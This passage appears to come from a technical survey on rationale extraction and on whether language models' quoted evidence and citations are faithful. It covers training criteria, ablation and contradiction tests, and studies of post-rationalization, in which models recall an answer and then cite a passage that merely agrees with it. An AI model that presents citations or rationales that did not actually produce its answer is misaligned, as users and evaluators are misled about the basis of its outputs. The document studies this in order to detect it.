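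The new examples can introduce their own shortcuts. If only the "cannot tell" documents are missing sentences, their length or abrupt transitions may reveal the label, so developers should also delete irrelevant sentences from the other documents. Rewritten pairs can teach the model to match words, because the label is always SUPPORTS when "four" appears in both the claim and the document. Adding paraphrases and sentences such as "it is a myth that Crawford married four times" makes word matching less reliable.

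Automatic deletion also requires complete annotation, which FEVER lacks, so some documents labelled "cannot tell" would still contain a proof. People should check a sample before training. They can also add the edited examples from a shortcut search such as UNMASK to the training data, but the final test set should come from different writers and contain different claims.

### Why the most informative text can be about the wrong thing

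Select-then-predict models usually learn to select whatever best predicts the label. In information theory, this means maximising the mutual information between the label Y and the selected text Z:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before reading anything, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the selection. Training approximates H(Y | Z) by minimising the prediction error.

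Beer reviews show why this can fail. Reviewers rate smell and taste separately, but good brands tend to do well on both. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, give a worked example. Half the beers come from good brands, whose smell and taste comments are each positive 90% of the time, compared with 10% for other brands. The smell rating agrees with the smell comment 90% of the time. If the taste comment is positive, then

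P(smell comment positive) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

P(smell rating positive) = 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756

The smell comment is the better clue, at 0.9, so a perfect search would choose it. But if the selector picks the taste comment first, the predictor learns to use it, which rewards the selector for picking it again. The model then reports a comment about taste as the rationale for a smell rating.

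The attacker in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* and Holvoet's corrective loss target a different fault, a private code between selector and predictor. The taste comment does predict the smell rating, so it isn't such a code. Researchers have therefore proposed other rules for choosing the text.

**Invariant rationalization.** Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, divide the data into groups called environments, such as brands of beer. They assume that the right evidence predicts the label equally well in every environment, while misleading evidence does not. They train one predictor that knows the environment and one that doesn't, and the selector minimises

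cost = Lᵢ + λ × h(Lᵢ − Lₑ)

Lᵢ is the loss of the predictor that does not receive the environment as input, Lₑ is the loss of the predictor that does, and h grows with Lᵢ − Lₑ. The selector is therefore penalized if adding the brand to the selected text improves the prediction of the label.

To test this, Chang and colleagues added commas and full stops to film reviews. The marks agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other, but only 10% and 30% in the test data. The standard model selected the added punctuation in 78% of test reviews and reached 72% accuracy. The invariant model never selected it and reached 87%.

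The method needs environments in which the shortcut's strength varies. For beer reviews, Chang and colleagues grouped the data by how well the other ratings predicted the target rating, which requires ratings for every aspect. If "did not" appeared in false claims equally often in every environment, the method would not remove that shortcut.

**Minimum conditional dependence.** Liu and colleagues look for a selection that makes the rest of the text irrelevant. Once a reader knows the smell comment, the taste comment should add nothing about the smell rating. They train the predictor on both full texts and selections, and train the selector to minimise the difference between the two predictions:

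cost = KL( P(Y | full text) ‖ P(Y | selected text) )

KL divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The method doesn't need environments, but it assumes that the label has no effect on the text. That assumption is reasonable if annotators label a finished text, but doubtful for datasets such as SNLI, whose writers received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it.

The criterion doesn't rule out a private code, which could also make the two predictions match. But the criterion did help in an experiment where the researchers started the selector with a tendency to signal the label. In the hardest version, their model scored an F1 of 63.1 against human marking, compared with 8.8 for the standard model.

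**Causal rationalization.** Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, reward a selection if each word in it matters. For each selected word, they compute

score = max(0, P(label | selection) − P(label | selection without the word))

Zhang and colleagues assume that the text contains everything relevant to the label. In their test, added punctuation agreed with the label 80% of the time. For smell ratings, the standard model selected 97.4% of the added marks and theirs selected 37.9%, but invariant rationalization was almost as good at 40.3%. For palate ratings (how the beer feels in the mouth), the standard model selected 55.7%, theirs 3.0% and invariant rationalization 7.2%. Testing each word separately is slow, so they check only a random sample during training and warn that the method doesn't scale well to long texts.

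**Treating misleading text as noise.** Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, look at the text that remains after removing the selection. They assume that removing a taste comment doesn't change the smell rating as long as the smell comment is still there. Misleading text then earns the selector no more than irrelevant text does. The selector maximises

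reward = KL( P(Y | full text) ‖ P(Y | remaining text) )

The predictor trains on the full text and on the text left after removing the selection, but never on the selection alone. The selection therefore doesn't decide the label, which makes it less faithful as a rationale. A developer who wants to guarantee that the selection decides the label has to train another predictor on the selected text.

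### How much the new criteria improved rationales

The 2024 paper compares these methods by their F1 against human-marked words when the selector keeps about a tenth of each beer review. The researchers didn't run every method with both kinds of network.

| Criterion | Appearance, recurrent | Aroma, recurrent | Palate, recurrent | Appearance, BERT | Aroma, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 | 43.5 | 52.4 | 25.2 | 32.0 |
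| Invariant | 36.2 | 40.1 | 39.5 | 36.7 | 33.2 |
| Conditional dependence | 63.9 | 65.8 | 53.1 | – | – |
| Causal | – | – | – | 39.0 | 49.1 |
| Misleading text as noise | 65.7 | 68.1 | 63.5 | 54.6 | 55.1 |

The newest criterion has the highest score in every column, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on how well the researchers tuned the standard model. The 2023 paper copied that model's results from earlier work and listed its F1 for appearance as 23.6, while the 2024 paper listed it as 60.0 on the same data. Both papers took the invariant model's scores with recurrent networks from the earlier work, so it may appear worse than the standard model only because the two were tuned differently.

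Conditional dependence scores only 3.9 points higher than the better-tuned standard model on appearance and 0.7 points higher on palate. It scores 22.3 points higher on aroma, but the standard model's aroma results varied by about that much between runs. The evidence for the newest criterion is stronger, especially on palate, but all these scores measure agreement with people, not faithfulness.

### What the criteria do with two valid proofs

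A beer review's taste comment is the wrong evidence for a smell rating, but both marriage sentences are correct evidence for SUPPORTS. The either-or model gives SUPPORTS a probability of 0.95 if its input contains at least one marriage sentence and 0.50 otherwise. The table applies three of the criteria to whole sentences for this model, using natural logarithms.

| Selected text | Conditional dependence (lower is better) | Causal score per sentence (higher is better) | Change from removing the selection (higher is better) |
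|---|---|---|---|
| Count sentence | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Divorce sentence | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Children sentence | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |

A rationale containing either proof or both satisfies the conditional dependence criterion, and the usual length penalty then favours selecting only one. Liu and colleagues prove that their criterion includes every direct cause of the label, which would mean both proofs. But the training loss measures only the change in the prediction, and one proof is enough to bring that change to 0. Invariant rationalization does not require both proofs either, because each would predict the label equally well in every environment.

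The causal score discourages reporting both sentences because neither is necessary when the other is selected. Zhang and colleagues intend this, as they want rationales without redundant words. Reporting only one sentence suits a user who needs one good reason, but not an editor who wants to know which sentences to correct.

The criterion based on the remaining text rewards a selection only if it includes both sentences. If the length limit allows just one, a valid proof scores the same as the sentence about Crawford's children. The pair may also be hard to find during training, because selecting either sentence alone doesn't improve the score.

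*Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem of diminishing returns. In its example, a reviewer writes "The food is very delicious" and "I like it very much". Either phrase predicts a positive label, so once a selector has found one, adding the other does little to improve the prediction. The paper's method instead selects text to which the network responds strongly, measured by the length of the vector that represents the text. Text that the network has not learned to use should produce a vector close to 0.

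Rewarding the selector for text that produces a long vector in the network can keep training it after the label is already certain, and this reportedly gives better rationales than the standard criterion. But a long vector doesn't show that the text is valid evidence, because a shortcut the network has learned can also produce one.

### One network that labels and explains

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, train a network to return a label together with a small set of words that is enough to preserve it. The network first reads the full text, predicts a label and scores each word. It then reads the text again with the low-scoring words hidden. The training cost is

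prediction error + λ × error in reproducing the first label + ξ × size of the selection

The researchers replaced the hidden words with either a mask token or random words. The table compares the results with those from Carter and colleagues' post-hoc search on an ordinary BERT model, using the mask token.

| Method | Film reviews: words reported | Film reviews: label kept | SNLI: words reported | SNLI: label kept |
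|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with masks | 29.0% | 98.1% | 39.0% | 95.9% |
| Trained with random words | 49.7% | 95.7% | 53.7% | 95.4% |
| Post-hoc search | 22.6% | 97.9% | 12.7% | 49.3% |

Training reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the network produced each explanation in about a thousandth of a second, while the search took 15 to 23 seconds. But the selections are long, and with random words their size is close to 50%, which is where selections settled in the researchers' image experiments when the penalty for size was almost zero. The network may therefore have learned little about which words to leave out.

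Bassan and colleagues call a selection faithful if it is sufficient to preserve the label, but the label still comes from the full text. For the Crawford claim, the size penalty favours reporting only one marriage sentence, even if the network used the other. A shortcut such as "did not" would also score very well if it preserved the label.

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, add a condition on the words left out. Their network also labels the full text and scores the words, with separate scores for each possible label. It then reads one version of the text that fades out the low-scoring words and another that fades out the high-scoring ones. The first should still produce the correct label c. The second incurs an extra cost if the label remains too likely:

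extra cost = max(0, P(c | text without the rationale) − α)

With α = 0.5, the either-or model has a loss of 0.45 if its rationale contains only one marriage sentence and zero if it contains both. The method therefore encourages complete evidence, although a length penalty favors shorter rationales. If the claim's wording determines the label, no selection from the document can lower the loss, so a loss that stays high is a useful warning of this problem.

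On film reviews, the network predicted labels with an F1 of 0.975, slightly above an ordinary classifier's 0.965. Its comprehensiveness score was 0.851, compared with 0.354 for a select-then-predict model with a complement predictor. The training directly rewards low confidence without the rationale, so the comprehensiveness score is partly a test of whether the training worked.

Brinner and Zarrieß deliberately don't train the classifier on the faded texts. This protects its accuracy and prevents it from learning a private code from the selector. It also lets the classifier keep any shortcut it learned from the full texts. The explanation may reveal a shortcut in the document, but the developer still has to change the data to remove it.

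Even a rationale that contains both marriage sentences doesn't show that each is enough alone. Glockner and colleagues' design labels every sentence separately, so with a small change it could list all the sentences that confidently produce the final label instead of only the best one. A developer would first have to train it on examples with missing and reversed evidence, or a word such as "never" in the claim could make it list irrelevant sentences. The change would help only when single sentences are sufficient. Glockner and colleagues also trained a version that could select two sentences, but even with supervision it found both the correct label and a complete gold rationale for only 7.1% of MultiRC items.

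## Checking the passages a language model quotes for its answer

A large language model can label a text and quote evidence for the label without special training, because a user can ask for both in one prompt. In a typical prompt from *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026), the model receives a contract and a hypothesis, and decides whether the contract entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Unless the answer is "not mentioned", the model must also copy the sentences that justify its decision.

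A program can easily check that the quoted words occur in the contract, but the label need not depend on them. The model's input includes the whole contract, so it can base the label on one clause and quote another. The label may also come from something the model learned in training.

### Memory as another source of evidence

Training leaves many facts stored in a language model's weights. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, or memory. If a model learned about Joan Crawford's marriages in training, it has a third proof of the claim besides the count sentence and the divorce sentence, and a tester cannot remove it by deleting text from the document.

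*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much models can do from memory. Five open models labelled claims as supported or refuted, first from the claim alone and then with the gold evidence. The table gives the range of accuracy across the five models.

| Dataset | Claim alone | Claim and gold evidence |
|---|---|---|
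| HOVER | 53–64% | 61–65% |
| FEVEROUS | 61–64% | 76–82% |
| ClimateFEVER | 72–83% | 79–85% |

On ClimateFEVER, the largest model scored 83% without evidence and 84% with it. The reported precision and recall imply that about 72% of those claims share one label, so 83% is only about 11 points better than always choosing that label. But the evidence added just one point, and a passage quoted with one of the model's labels would often have made no difference to which label it chose.

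Claim-only scores can also reflect wording that hints at the label. The researchers did not train these models on the three datasets, so the models had less chance to learn which phrases go with which label. Bernardelle and colleagues acknowledge that the models may still have seen the datasets in pretraining.

### Correct and faithful citations

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) studied systems in which a language model answers from retrieved documents and cites them. They call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also causally influenced the statement.

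Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that confirms it. The citation is correct, but it is unfaithful if the model recalled the answer and then attached a document that matched. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The reader sees the same output whether or not the model used the document to answer. A model that only matches words might even cite a document about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears in it.

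They looked for such matching in Command R+, a model designed to answer from retrieved documents. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different document and asked the question again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but the first answer had not cited it, and 55% if the first answer had cited it for something else.

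Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control run without the planted phrase. The control showed that a high citation rate in this test can easily mislead. When the answer already cited a document elsewhere, the model cited that document somewhere in 79% to 90% of its new answers with the planted phrase, and in 100% without it. The control rate was 100% because the researchers had chosen those documents for being cited.

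Their main measure therefore uses relevant passages that the model had not cited, and checks which sentence the new citation belongs to. Planting the phrase led the model to cite the altered passage for 9% to 15% of statements on three datasets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a dataset of web pages. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

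This shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the article both times. The planted words are also weak evidence for the answer, since they followed a sentence about the Joker and look like the start of the answer.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. Two cited about as unfaithfully as the original model, and the third was slightly worse. The study would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points, so rewarding correct answers did not substantially improve the citations.

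One possible reason is that models produce the answer and the citation separately. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone cannot show whether a citation is faithful, so it examines a model's internal components. According to a summary in *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026), the first paper found that one 8-billion-parameter model chose citations by shallow rules, in parallel with producing the answer.

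### Contradicting the passages

In tests of six open models, Abbas, Zia and Windridge looked for a number, often a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. They classed the statement as based on the passages if the model now gave the false number, and as based on memory if it repeated the original.

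In one example, the passages about *Smokey and the Bandit* were changed to date the film to 1952. One model still dated it to 1977, and cited three passages for a sentence that included that date.

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share of statements from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. It was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters gave citations for 89% to 100% of their statements from memory, about the same as for statements from the passages.

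The rates depend on how believable the false number is. For the largest Qwen model, the rate was 8.5% when the researchers moved a year by two to five years, and 17.6% when they moved it by 120 to 200. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the smaller change gives a better estimate. An earlier version of the experiment left the passage titles unchanged, so a model could read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Changing the titles too, and excluding questions that contained the number, cut the rate for the 7-billion-parameter model from 18.7% to 8.2%.

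The test can also underestimate how often the model uses its memory. Without any documents, that 7-billion-parameter model could produce the original number for 220 statements, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of them. It may still have used its memory for some of those 191 when the passages gave the original number, much as the backup model for the Crawford claim normally uses one proof but can use the other.

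Abbas and colleagues also tried four automatic checkers that judge whether a passage supports a statement. None could usefully separate statements based on memory from those based on the passages. The researchers attribute this to post-rationalization, in which a model recalls an answer and then cites a passage that agrees with it. That is a good reason to expect such checkers to fail on ordinary documents, but it doesn't explain this result, because the altered passages no longer contained the recalled number and a competent checker should have noticed the mismatch.

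Memory had more influence in a fact-checking experiment reported in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to label claims repeatedly without evidence, then gave them evidence that contradicted their answers. When a model had been right every time, it kept the right label despite misleading evidence in 30% to 72% of cases, depending on the model. When it had been wrong every time, accurate evidence corrected it in only 25% to 44% of cases. If a model keeps a wrong label after reading accurate evidence, no passage it quotes from that evidence can justify the label.

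Sun and colleagues count a model as successful when it keeps a correct label despite misleading evidence. This is sensible if users want to know whether a claim is true, but the same behaviour is an error if they want to know what a document supports. An evaluator therefore has to decide which task the system is meant to perform.

### Removing the cited sentences

In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) removed the sentences a model had cited, asked it to label the claim again, and repeated this for up to four rounds. Ideally, the model would switch to "not enough information" after the first removal. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each model kept on FEVER.

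| Model | After one removal | After four removals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 33% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 32% |

Deng and colleagues take the persistent labels as a sign that the models rely on memory. Redundant evidence probably explains part of the first column, because the figures fell substantially between the first round and the fourth, and removing sentences gradually eliminates the alternative proofs in a document without changing what the model has memorized. The models may also have become less likely to answer as the documents shrank, so the fourth round doesn't measure memory precisely either.

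The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each claim twice, once with its evidence and once without, where the correct answer was "not enough information". The resulting model labelled 95.7% of claims correctly from the full text and kept only 1% of its accuracy after one removal. A model fine-tuned in the ordinary way kept 89%. But the ordinary training data contained no claims labelled "not enough information", so that model was unlikely to give this answer.

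### When passages repeat each other

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) studies how explanation methods divide credit when the input repeats information. In its example, a traveller asks three people the way to a café. Two say to turn left, the third says to take the second right, and the traveller turns left. An explanation that credits all three equally is wrong, because the third person's advice did not lead to the left turn.

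Attention weights make a similar error by spreading credit over overlapping passages. In 30 tests with GPT-2, attention scored 0.84 on a measure of this splitting (lower is better), while removing one part of the input at a time scored 0.01. Removal had a different fault, in one example giving 92% of the credit to the question and almost none to the passages, because the model has nothing to answer without a question.

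The researchers' own method, RISE, scores each part of the input by what it adds to the rest:

score(Cᵢ) = I(Cᵢ; T | other parts) / Σⱼ I(Cⱼ; T | other parts)

Here Cᵢ is one part of the input, such as a passage, and T is the model's output. I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much Cᵢ reveals about T to someone who already knows the other parts. Dividing each score by their total turns the scores into shares.

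If two passages are exact copies, RISE scores both 0 because neither adds anything to the other. The researchers prove this, although in the café example they want the first person to get the credit and the second to get none. If a model can use either marriage sentence, RISE would give both little or no credit, just as deleting them one at a time does. RISE and single removals scored the same in the GPT-2 tests. In a separate test of 20 duplicated or paraphrased prompts, attention split credit less than RISE did (0.29 compared with 0.50).

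RISE can therefore find information that only one passage supplies, but it cannot identify which of two equivalent passages the model used. The same problem arises when the model can already supply a fact from its training, because a passage that repeats the fact adds little and will score low whether or not the model used that passage.

### Asking a model which evidence was enough

A tester can ask the model about redundancy and check the answer, instead of inferring redundancy from scores. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) did this with ten models that read text and images, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each task supplied two inputs, such as the plot summary and the poster of a film whose genres the model had to name.

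Each model answered with both inputs present and stated which answer it would have given from each input alone. The researchers then ran it on each input alone. If each input alone led to the same answer as the two together, either was enough. If only one did, that input was enough, and if neither did, the model needed both. The researchers applied this rule to the models' statements and to the actual runs.

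| Task | Category | Stated | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres from summary and poster | Both needed | 14.3% | 38% |
| Film genres from summary and poster | Only the text | 48.8% | 25.5% |
| Parity of a function, as text and image | Either enough | 92.6% | 80.9% |
| Maximum flow in a network, as text and image | Either enough | 88.3% | 54.6% |
| Driving questions, with two sets of camera views | Either enough | 41.3% | 59.3% |

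The parity and flow tasks deliberately provide the same information in the text and the image. But on the flow task, the model's answer from either input alone matched its answer from both only 54.6% of the time. If a model reads one input badly, the two may not be interchangeable for it, even if they would be for a careful reader.

The driving task shows the opposite problem. Annotators had marked the camera view that supports each answer, and the researchers put that view in only one of the two sets. When the model gave the same answer from each set, it had therefore answered once without the marked view. Unless the annotators missed useful evidence in the other set, many of these cases were guesses or shortcuts that the rule counted as redundancy. Running the model with no images would have helped identify them.

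When the models' statements pointed to only one camera set, it was the set with the marked view 97.3% of the time, compared with 86.9% when the actual runs pointed to only one set. The statements therefore matched the gold evidence better than the models' behaviour did, which makes them plausible but doesn't show that they are faithful.

The researchers also gave models one input and asked how the other would change their answer. For film genres, the typical model predicted a change in 9.6% of cases, but the answer actually changed in 70.1%. A more lenient rule for comparing lists of genres lowered the rate of actual changes only to 62.9%. When a model reported that its single input was insufficient, it was usually right, but it reported this in only 13.9% of the cases where the other input changed its answer. Asking for these reports altered some answers, though large gaps remained when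 the researchers used the same prompt for both sides of the comparison.

### Evidence that stated reasons are informative

Models' explanations can still be useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it.

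The researchers report the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain ranged from 11% to 37%, so the best explanations eliminated about a third of the prediction errors. A model's own explanation was also more useful than one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, averaged over the best models in each family. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about it that an outsider lacks. But other models' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of it came from reasons an outsider could also have supplied.

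In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to let the car continue, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

These results are averages over short descriptions with a few listed features, and the normalized gain varied from 6% on the ethical dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. They also come from stated reasons, not quoted passages. They are compatible with the findings of Javadov and colleagues, because an explanation can correctly name an important feature without showing whether other evidence would have been enough.

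### A test for one quoted passage

To check a single quotation, a tester can remove it, contradict it, and ask the question with no document. In an example with invented probabilities, a model labels the claim "Joan Crawford has had four marriages" as SUPPORTS and quotes the sentence that gives the number of marriages. It can also answer REFUTES or "cannot tell".

| What the model receives | Probability of SUPPORTS (invented) |
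|---|---|
| The full document | 0.97 |
| The document without the count sentence | 0.96 |
| The document with both marriage sentences rewritten to describe three marriages | 0.08 |
| No document | 0.90 |

Removing the quoted sentence lowered the probability by only 0.01, so the model didn't need it. The divorce sentence could have replaced it, and the last row suggests that the model's memory could have too. The third row shows that the model follows the document when the document contradicts its memory. The tester can conclude that the quotation is correct and that the document can change the label, but can't tell from these runs whether the model used the quoted sentence, the divorce sentence or its memory for the original answer.

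If the third row had been 0.95, the document would not have determined the label. If the second and fourth rows had both been close to 0, the model would have needed the count sentence, at least in this document.

The 0.90 without a document could come from a tendency to answer SUPPORTS rather than from memory. To check, the tester can give the model the claim "Joan Crawford has had three marriages", again with no document. A SUPPORTS probability of 0.05 would point to memory, while another 0.90 would point to the tendency. The prompt for these runs should allow general knowledge, because a model told to use only the evidence may answer "cannot tell" even if it could answer correctly from memory.

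The tester can also make the model's memory less useful by replacing Crawford and her husband with invented people in both the claim and the document. Suppose the probability is then 0.96 with the full document, 0.94 with the count sentence removed and 0.06 with both marriage sentences removed. The model can evidently use the divorce sentence, and it needs at least one of the two sentences when it can't rely on memory. But it may still answer from memory when the claim is about Crawford.

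When contradicting a passage, the tester should choose a believable change and make it everywhere the fact appears, including headings. If the system returns labels without probabilities, the tester can run each version many times with random sampling and count how often it gives each answer. Reading the answers also helps, because some models follow an altered passage but flag the passage as doubtful. The largest Qwen model in the study by Abbas and colleagues did this in about a quarter of all its cases. In one, it gave the altered date of 2029 for the last season of *Jersey Shore*, then added that the passages might contain an error.
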